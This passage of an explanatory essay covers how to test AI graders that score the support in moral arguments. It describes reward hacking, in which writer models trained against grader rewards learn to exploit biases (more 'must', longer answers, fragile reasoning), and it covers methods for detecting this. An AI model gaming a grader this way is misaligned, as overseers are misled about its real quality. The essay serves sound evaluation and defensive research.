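A simpler explanation, though, is that the questions still included the premises, and a reader can often work out a conclusion from those. In one sample question, the premises are that refusing a machine that guarantees pleasure would be irrational if pleasure were all that mattered, and that refusing it is not irrational. It follows that pleasure isn't all that matters, which a reader can see without the original passage. Removing the passage from the questions about *premises* would have been a closer test of gap repair, but the researchers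 didn't try that.

These results are preliminary. One person built the answer key from arguments that a single model had extracted, and the model that marked the answers agreed only moderately with a human marker (kappa 0.52).

### Checking a reconstruction with a solver

Once a grader has listed its premises, a computer program can check whether they are enough to prove the conclusion. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, automated this for criticisms that reviewers had made of AI research papers. Their system works in a loop:

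1. A language model writes out the stated and unstated premises and the conclusion, and translates them into formal logic.
2. A solver checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again.
3. The model translates the result back into English and judges whether it is faithful to the reviewer's argument. If it isn't, the loop starts again, up to ten times.

With this feedback, the share of valid reconstructions rose from 89.5% to 100%, and people's ratings of their faithfulness rose from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5.

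A perfect validity rate doesn't mean that all the reviewers argued well, because the system adds whatever premises an argument needs to be valid. In one case, it added, in effect, the premise that a paper which fails to provide insights lacks them. Any argument can be made valid this way. Even without P1, the farming argument passes the solver if someone adds "If P2, P3 and P4 are true, most buyers ought not to buy factory-farmed meat."

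The added premises are more informative than the solver's result. If the damaged version needs a new claim about animal suffering and the control version doesn't, the tester has found the defect. The solver can also show that a grader has omitted a premise from its list, but only for arguments meant to be deductively valid. If P2 has exceptions, for example, P1 to P3 don't prove C even when no premise is missing.

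Writing out the unstated premises may also help graders agree. Ryu and colleagues found that people's ratings of a criticism diverged when it contained a false unstated premise, or a mixture of true and false ones. GPT-5 agreed with people more when both judged each premise (kappa 0.35) than when both judged whole arguments (kappa 0.18). That agreement was about whether the premises were true, so it isn't evidence that the same method would improve scores for support.

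### Halo effects

A halo effect can make a grader pass or fail. If the paragraph seems thin without P1, a grader may lower all its ratings, including sufficiency, without identifying what is missing. The same grader may miss the deletion in an elegantly written paragraph and rate everything highly.

Ratings can also fall together for good reasons, since removing a premise may make an argument less clear. The tester should therefore choose a quality unrelated to P1, such as spelling, and vary it separately from P1. The support scores below are invented.

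| Version | Correct spelling | Careless spelling |
|---|---|---|
| With P1 | 8 | 6 |
| Without P1 | 5 | 3 |

This grader does respond to the missing premise, taking off 3 points whatever the spelling. But it also takes off 2 points for careless spelling, which has no effect on support. If the scores were 8 and 6 in both rows, the grader would be responding only to the spelling.

Even if a model rates each quality in a separate conversation, the same general impression could influence every rating. A more specific instruction might help. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German law, uses a grading prompt that forbids punishing one error twice. If a student makes an early mistake, the grader should assess the later reasoning as though the intermediate result were correct.

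### Agreement with the conclusion, and length

Belief bias is hard to distinguish from gap repair because people who accept C usually accept P1 too. A vegetarian who doesn't notice that P1 was deleted might have filled it in, or might not have checked the argument because they agreed with its conclusion.

Deleting a premise from both sides of a stance pair can help distinguish gap repair from belief in C, as long as the vegetarian accepts the premise deleted from the opposing argument. "Factory farming gives people cheap, nutritious food" might be such a premise. If the opposing argument's score doesn't change either, gap repair is the likelier explanation, because the vegetarian has no wish to help that argument. If its score falls, belief in C probably explains the missed deletion of P1. The tester should use a separate session, preferably after the scoring, to ask which claims the grader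 accepts.

To test whether a grader is responding to length, the tester can replace the deleted premise with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the score falls when P1 is deleted but recovers when a seven-word sentence about the history of meat is added, the score probably depends on length. The tester can also add one, three and then five such sentences to the complete argument. Support stays the same throughout, so a score that keeps rising can't be tracking it.

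### Counting considerations

A grader could also pass a deletion test by checking whether the text mentions certain topics. Rubrics that list the points a good answer should contain make this more likely.

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for assessing answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each criterion, a language model reads the answer and replies yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning response meet the rubric criterion?" Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and an answer scores 100 if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted one.

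In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to turn back because a climber called Alex shows signs of altitude sickness. One criterion gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, and another gives 2 points for considering the threat to grant funding if the team turns back.

Suppose an answer recommends turning back for the sake of Alex's safety. The grant is a reason *against* that conclusion, so deleting it can't weaken the support for turning back. Deleting it would still lower the score by about 4 out of 100, because the weights of the 20 criteria in this rubric add up to 51. The penalty is fair if the score is meant to reward a thorough moral analysis, which was the aim of MoReBench, but it would be a mistake in a score for support.

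Only two of the 20 criteria concern the connection between the conclusion and the rest of the answer, and they account for about 10 of the 100 points. An answer could mention everything on the list, recommend something that none of it supports, and still score about 90. Other rubrics may give the connection more weight, since the experts' instructions mention conclusions that follow from their premises.

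Longer answers have more chances to mention each point, so Chiu and colleagues also report a score corrected for length. They multiply a model's average score by 1,000 and divide by the average number of characters in its answers. If a tester applied this correction to a single argument, deleting a supporting premise could raise the corrected score even though it lowered the original one. For example, if the deletion lowered the original score from 60 to 57 but shortened the text from 1,000 characters to 900, the corrected score would rise from 60 to 63.

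Chiu and colleagues checked whether their scores distinguish good reasoning from bad. Experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality answers to 30 dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly. But for the low-quality answers, the experts were told both to ignore important considerations and to barely connect the considerations to the conclusion. The missing considerations alone could explain the lower scores.

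In another check, two groups of experts wrote high-quality answers with opposite conclusions. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which isn't a significant difference. This makes it less likely that bias towards particular conclusions explains the scores.

### A list that outscores an argument

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models list their own criteria for a good answer to each dilemma instead of answering it. They then measured how much of the human rubric each list covered and compared that coverage with the models' scores for ordinary answers to the same 100 dilemmas.

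| Model | Ordinary answer | List of criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 | 11.7 |

The lists of criteria contained no argument, yet they scored higher than the answers. One would expect this if the scores depend mostly on whether a text mentions the right considerations.

The comparison isn't exact, because the same grading model had different instructions for the two tasks. It judged whether an ordinary answer met the criterion, but for a list it judged whether any item expressed the same underlying point, even if the item was phrased as a failure to avoid. The list standard is probably easier to meet. Grading the lists with the original prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

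Zhu and Lazar conclude, more optimistically, that models are better at moral reasoning than earlier work suggested. The lists do show that the models can identify the relevant considerations, and leaving one out of an answer doesn't prove that a model is unaware of it. But the lists from four much smaller models also covered 81% to 86% of the human rubrics, while their answers scored only 53 to 58. Knowing what to mention and building an argument from it seem to be different skills. Zhu and Lazar accept this distinction, and say that the current rubric method can't test for fallacies and coherence.

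Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria were too demanding. One required an answer to consider the legal consequences of retracting a research paper and explain how they affected the reasoning. An answer could fail this criterion but pass a model's version, which required only acknowledging the legal risks. Zhu and Lazar object that the human criterion combines two requirements. For a support test, however, the second requirement is the valuable one and should be a separate criterion.

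When models rewrote 44% of the human criteria to make them more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, then scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can organise moral considerations well. It could equally mean that the new criteria are so easy to meet that an answer with adequate coverage scores as well as one with good reasoning.

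### Keeping the considerations and breaking the connections

To find out whether a grader is counting considerations, the tester should keep all of them and break the connections between them. In the farming argument, P3 could take either of these forms:

- **Connected:** "Most buyers gain little from choosing factory-farmed meat over the alternatives, and the size of the gain matters."
- **Broken:** "Most buyers gain something from choosing factory-farmed meat over the alternatives, and the size of the gain matters."

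Both sentences are about how much buyers gain, and they are the same length. But P2 applies only when the gain is minor, and the broken version has no premise stating that it is. A grader that counts considerations should give both versions the same score, while one that tracks support should score the broken version lower. A grader that fills gaps in the argument might also miss the difference, so the tester should use the "as written" instruction.

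The opposite edit removes a consideration without reducing support. The tester can score the argument with and without the concession "Factory-farmed meat is often cheaper". If the score for support falls when the concession is removed, the grader is probably rewarding coverage.

An instruction may discourage a grader from counting. For example, the prompt in *BenGER* gives no points for keywords that the student neither defines nor applies to the case. Comparing the connected and broken versions would also test whether a grader follows such an instruction.

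### From the pattern of results to the next test

More than one explanation may apply to the same grader, so the tester should run the next test even when the pattern looks clear.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No drop after deleting P1, but a clear drop under "as written" | Gap repair | Replace factory farming with an invented practice |
| No drop after deleting P1 under any instruction | The grader misses the gap or ignores support | Delete P1 and P4 together, then ask directly what is missing |
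| The support score falls when only the spelling gets worse | Halo effect | Vary spelling and support separately, and score each in a new conversation |
| The score drops only when the grader rejects the conclusion | Belief in the conclusion | Delete a premise the grader accepts from an argument whose conclusion it rejects |
| The score drops after deleting P1, and padding restores it | Length | Add one, three and five neutral sentences to the complete argument |
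| The score drops when a consideration disappears, but not when a connection breaks | Counting considerations | Add a concession, then remove it |
| The score drops after deleting P1 or breaking a connection, but not after control edits | The grader probably tracks support | Repeat with new topics, opposite conclusions and another prompt |

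## Testing a grader that is used to train a model

A developer can use a grader's scores to train a language model to argue better. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the writer) produces several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the writer to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. After enough rounds, the writer's arguments may be quite different from the human-written arguments that the tester used to check the grader.

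Suppose a grader scores support on a ten-point scale but also adds 0.3 points for every "must" in the text. People rarely use the word more than once or twice in a short argument, and usually when their case is strong, so the flaw hardly affects the scores of human-written arguments. If deleting P1 lowers the score of the farming argument by 3 points and a control edit makes no difference, the grader passes. But a writer can also gain 3 points by writing "must" ten times, which is much easier than finding another good reason for C.

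A tester who suspected this could add the word to a few arguments and check whether their scores changed. But training produces many changes that nobody thought to test, and reinforces those that raise the score.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

On this account, reward hacking happens when training teaches the writer to match the grader's bias instead of producing better arguments. If a writer produces eight arguments with equal support, only bias and noise determine which one scores highest. Noise favours a different kind of argument each time, so its effect averages out over many rounds, but bias keeps favouring the same kind.

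According to the review of earlier work in *RubricArmor* (2026), training against a learned reward past a certain point lowers the scores that a more trusted grader gives the results. Writers can also learn to meet a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their answers falls.

### A model that judged its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this kind of training on moral arguments, hoping that rewarding a model for arguing well would also improve its moral judgement.

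The test began with 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, nearly half of them from *Les Misérables*. It kept the 156 in which, according to a logic solver, someone could fulfil either of the competing duties but not both. Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical standpoints, such as Kant's or the utilitarians'. The same model then judged all 28 pairs within each set of eight, in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order.

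The judging prompt required the model to consider all fifteen quality dimensions from Wachsmuth and colleagues, then give verdicts on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. Support was therefore one of many influences on the reward, alongside others such as credibility and emotional appeal.

Before training, the researchers checked the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. For about two thirds of the pairs, the judge picked the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were shown, and 78.5% of those choices matched the human ratings. The match rose to 93.3% where people clearly preferred one argument and fell to 55%, close to guessing, where they hardly preferred either.

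That is a reasonable result for a small model, but it shows agreement about quality, which a judge can reach without tracking support. The check also didn't predict how the judge would treat the writer's arguments. On the human-written pairs, the judge's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric. On the writer's arguments, the overall reward followed dialectic most closely (a correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53). The two measurements aren't directly comparable, but the change in order suggests that a grader can weigh these qualities differently on a new kind of text.

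The judge shared its weights with the writer, so training changed it too. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, its accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of pairs it couldn't decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its preference changed more often when the order of the pair was switched. A tester who looked only at accuracy on decided pairs would have missed this.

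### From "because" to "must"

The writer worked through the dilemmas twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers. In one early answer about execution, it said that human beings have unconditional worth *because* they are rational and can give themselves the moral law. In a later answer to the same prompt, it said that "we *must*" set aside sentimentality and calculations of benefit and turn to Kant's categorical imperative.

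This happened across the dilemmas. "Because" became 22% to 29% less common under four of the five ethical standpoints and hardly changed under the fifth, social contract theory. "Must" and "should" became more common under all five. Of all the language features the researchers measured, the judge's rewards favoured these two words most. Part of the increase came from longer answers, since allowing for length reduced it from 1.01 to 0.26 standard deviations.

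The arguments grew from an average of 780 words to 1,078, although the reward included a penalty for length. The penalty compared each argument with the other seven in its group, so it discouraged an argument from being longer than the others but did not penalise them if all eight grew together. A developer who tested the penalty on a single group would see longer arguments penalised and conclude that it worked.

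Fewer uses of "because" don't prove that the arguments contained less support, since a sentence can give the same reason without that word, as in "Factory farming causes animals intense suffering, so shoppers must avoid it." The later answers also made fewer concessions and moved more directly to a verdict. That could mean weaker support or just less hedging, depending on what the writer left out.

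The researchers then tested the model's own moral judgement on questions it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
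| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but worse at understanding fables and slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. Its moral sycophancy, or tendency to side with whoever was telling the story, stayed about the same.

The figures for framing are the least certain, because the model scored its own replies. When a larger Gemma model that was not used in the training scored the same replies, it classed 54.3% as accepting the framing before training and 58.6% afterwards. The two models applied very different standards for what counts as accepting the framing, but the share increased under both.

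Consistency was also easy to get without any training. With four well-chosen examples in its prompt, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the order changed. Even random examples brought the figure down to 4.3%. But the well-chosen examples made the model accept the user's framing in 29% of cases, so they were no better at producing sound judgement.

The researchers ran each version of the training only once, so some of the differences may not recur. Two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning, gave similar gains in consistency and somewhat more sycophancy. No version used a separate, fixed judge, so it is unclear whether the problem comes from self-judgement or from rewarding argument quality in general.

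No person rated the trained model's arguments either. All the results in the table concern the model's own verdicts and advice, so they are weak evidence of whether its premises supported its conclusions. The judge may have rewarded a style of argument that had little to do with support. Or the arguments may have improved without improving the model's own judgment.

### A proposed test of the later arguments

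Premise tests could help to distinguish these possibilities. What follows is a proposal, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did nothing like it.

The tester would take pairs of arguments that the model wrote for the same dilemma and standpoint, one before training and one after, and keep the pairs that reach the same recommendation. An editor would then rewrite each argument in the style of the other without adding or removing a premise. The editor should not reword the recommendation, because changing "ought not to" to "must never" would make the conclusion stronger, and the same premises would support it less well.

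This gives four texts. People who don't know where the texts came from would score only the support in them, and the trained model would judge them as it did in training. Here is one possible result, with invented scores out of ten.

| Premises from | Style from | Trained model's score | People's score for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 6 | 7 |
| Before training | After training | 8 | 7 |
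| After training | Before training | 5 | 5 |
| After training | After training | 7 | 5 |

In this example, the later premises give less support, and people score them lower. The model's score falls by one point for the weaker premises but rises by two for the new style, so it rates the text from the end of its own training above the text from the start. If people had given all four texts a 7, training would have changed the style but not the support. If they had scored the later premises higher, the model's poorer results on the fables would need another explanation.

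The tester could also delete supporting premises from the later arguments and make control edits. If careful readers find that a deletion weakens the support but the trained judge doesn't lower its score, the judge is at fault. If readers find that deleting almost any sentence makes no difference, the longer answers may be mostly padding or may state each reason several times. Deleting every statement of one reason at once would show which.

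### When the test becomes the reward

If deleting a premise shows whether an argument depends on it, a developer might consider rewarding a model for writing arguments that pass this test. Researchers have tried something similar with the reasoning that models write before answering a puzzle.

Such a model can reach its answer by a shortcut and then write out reasoning that did not affect the answer. One remedy is to cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer immediately. If the answer changes, the missing part presumably mattered, and the model gets a bonus. Another remedy is to insert a mistake into the reasoning and give the same bonus if the answer changes.

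Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these bonuses in *CRoS* by training Gemma-3 4B on logic puzzles and number grids. They added each bonus to a reward for correct answers. In the table, "cut-off A" checks whether the answer changes, and "cut-off B" measures how much the probability of the original answer changes.

| Reward | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Accuracy on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |
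|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 1,890 | 41.8% |
| Plus cut-off A | 350 | 34.2% |
| Plus cut-off B | 316 | 34.2% |
| Plus inserted mistakes | 754 | 43.0% |

With the cut-off bonuses, the reasoning became much shorter and less informative. A model grader judged 41% of the steps informative with cut-off A and 31% with cut-off B, compared with 52% when only the answer counted. This is probably because a model that works out its answer clearly and early will give the same answer after the cut, and so earn no bonus. A model that writes little of use has to guess when the reasoning is cut off, and its guess will often differ from the answer it gives after the full reasoning.

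The inserted mistakes instead discouraged self-correction. A model that corrects the mistake keeps its original answer and loses the bonus, while a model that follows the mistake gets it. The share of responses containing words such as "wait" or "actually", a rough sign of self-correction, fell from 18% to 12%. On one number game, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Accuracy didn't fall at the normal difficulty, as the table shows, but it fell from 18.8% to 15.2% on the hardest puzzles.

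Other results are more favorable to these rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) devised cut-off B in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* and reported that it made a small Qwen model's reasoning clearer without lowering accuracy. They got the same result with a bonus for sufficiency, which the model received if a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

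The two teams used different models and puzzles, which may explain the disagreement. The training data did matter. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on number grids alone, accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles was 43.4% with cut-off B and 39.2% when only correct answers were rewarded. Cut-off A still did badly, at 29%.

### What a deletion reward would do to arguments

All of these experiments used puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A moral argument starts with its conclusion already chosen, so a writer couldn't earn the bonus by guessing. But rewarding a large drop after deleting a premise would still encourage bad arguments, as the earlier calculation for the undecided reader shows.

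| Argument | Probability of C | Probability without P1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| P1 to P4 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| P1 to P5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The argument with the least support has the largest drop in score. A writer rewarded for a large drop would learn to write fragile arguments. It would leave out P4, because an independent reason makes the drop smaller, and would never include a second piece of evidence for the animals' suffering. Rewarding the writer for being easy to mislead with an inserted falsehood would be no better, because a writer that had already answered the likely objections would be harder to mislead and so would earn less reward.

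Yu, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the steps of the reasoning instead, so that all the information stays in the text. Their bonus, also called CRoS, is larger when the original answer becomes less probable after the shuffle. It gave the best accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles, 46.8%. When a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer, the trained model mentioned this in 34% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. However, it followed misleading hints more often than any of the other models, and it declined questions that have no answer less often.

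Shuffling works better for puzzles than for arguments. P1 to P4 support C equally well in any order, so a good moral argument might get no bonus. The writer could also raise its bonus by filling the paragraph with phrases such as "such suffering" and "for this reason", which stop making sense when the sentences are reordered.

It is safer to reward the writer for how much support its argument has and use the deletion test only on the grader. The grader doesn't write the arguments, so it can't make them fragile, but it can still learn to pass the test for the wrong reason.

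### Training a grader on edited pairs

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained graders on deliberately edited answers, using a method they call Crome. The graders were reward models for general questions, mathematics, programming and safety, and were not designed with moral arguments in mind.

A language model first listed the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then rewrote an existing answer to make one of those qualities better or worse. The grader learned to prefer the better version. Because the rewrite was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the original, the grader couldn't reliably choose the better answer just by recognising which one had been rewritten. A tester training a grader to judge support could do the same by adding P1 to arguments that lack it and deleting it from complete ones.

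The method also needs training pairs that differ only in ways the grader should ignore. Srivastava and colleagues attached the same unrelated question to two answers and labelled the pair a tie. If neither text answers the question, the grader shouldn't prefer the longer or more polished one. Xu and colleagues also gave reward models the wrong question, but only to test them. For arguments, the tester could keep the complete and damaged premises about farming and replace the conclusion C with "The city should build more bicycle lanes". Neither set of premises supports that conclusion, so the grader should score the two arguments equally.

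During training, the grader's preference depends on the difference between its scores:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For an edited pair, training pushes this probability towards 1 for the better text. For a tie, it pushes the probability towards 0.5, which requires equal scores.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Crome chose the better answer 87.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also edits the training data, scored 82.5%. The gains were largest for safety and reasoning. With a different base model, Crome did worse than RRM on a difficult set of chat questions, scoring 61.7% to RRM's 64.8%.

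The researchers also changed the texts in 23 ways that were supposed to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant material. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23, although its training didn't include those changes. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to the unaltered texts, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its advantage on altered texts came from being more accurate to begin with.

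To put more pressure on Crome, Srivastava and colleagues had it pick the best of 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers, and GPT-4 compared its choice with an ordinary reward model's. Encouragingly, Crome's choice won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, whatever the number of answers. But picking the best of 32 still puts much less pressure on a grader than training does, because the model writing the answers never learns from the scores and so can't develop new ways to fool the grader.

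Srivastava and colleagues accept that Crome may not be robust to superficial features very different from those in its training pairs, and that language models make imperfect edits. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features with fixed rules and simple substitutions instead of free-form rewriting. Rules are easier to check, but it would be hard to write one that removes P1 from an ordinary paragraph without leaving "such suffering" behind.

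### Retesting while the model trains

If the grader's scores feed into training, the tester should repeat the support test at regular intervals on arguments the writer has just produced. Each round needs new edits, control edits and human checks of both. When the writer and the grader share weights, as in the DeepMind experiment, the tester should also use the current version of the grader.

The tester should read some of the highest-scoring arguments, where a successful trick will appear first, and turn anything suspicious into a new control edit. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that models fooled rubric graders with long evaluations of their own work. To test for this, the tester could add "This argument has now answered every serious objection" to the farming paragraph, which shouldn't raise the support score.

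A developer should keep some kinds of edit out of the grader's training and use them only for testing. For instance, the developer could train the grader on deleted and swapped premises, then test it on reversed conclusions and broken connections. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) uses this design for software that predicts whether a robot's actions will succeed. The researchers left one type of failure out of the training data at a time, then tested the software on that type.

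Two of the paper's cautions also apply to arguments. The training data could still include other failures based on the same demonstrations, so the experiment tested new types of failure but not new source material. A tester should therefore keep some topics, as well as some edits, out of the training data. The software also became more pessimistic about actions that succeeded, which made its improvement on failures look larger than it was. Likewise, a grader that has only become harsher can seem to have learned to spot missing premises. The control edits are meant to detect this.

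*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect learning from some alterations to carry over to others. Developers can calibrate its methods for detecting and correcting unstable preferences on alterations they make themselves, and the methods also worked on alterations that weren't in the calibration data. They haven't been tested on entirely new families of alteration.

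Rotating the criteria makes it harder for a writer to specialise in satisfying one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removed a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step and scored all answers to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. It trained models on medical and science questions and used a stronger grader to check progress on other benchmarks. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. A grader of moral arguments could similarly alternate between questions about relevance, sufficiency and missing premises. Rotation won't help much, though, if the grader favours long answers under every criterion.

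A measure that isn't part of the reward can also reveal gaming. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues worried that their sufficiency bonus would teach the model to copy the question into its reasoning. For evaluation only, they built a stricter measure that first removed any paraphrase of the question. Scores on this measure rose too, so copying didn't explain the whole improvement.

For arguments, human scores for support are the most important outside measure. The invented results below are for a ten-point scale.

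| Stage of training | Grader's average score | Support-specific drop, familiar edits | Support-specific drop, reserved edits | People's average score for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Halfway | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| End | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Until halfway through training, people agree that the model's arguments are improving. After that, the grader's scores keep rising while people's scores fall. The grader still passes the tests that use the familiar edits, so a tester who used only those would miss the problem. The developer should go back to the model from the halfway point and find out what the later arguments have in common.

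Fluent writing can mislead people too, so some of the texts they score should be pairs of an original and an edited version, where the edit is known to strengthen or weaken the argument's support. If people miss deleted premises as often as the grader does, their scores can't show whether the arguments improved.

The reserved edits become less useful as tests when the developer uses the results to change the grader. If a developer retrains the grader whenever it fails on reversed conclusions, or keeps whichever version handles them best, reversed conclusions have become part of the training. The tester should hold back at least one kind of edit until the developer has finished changing the grader.
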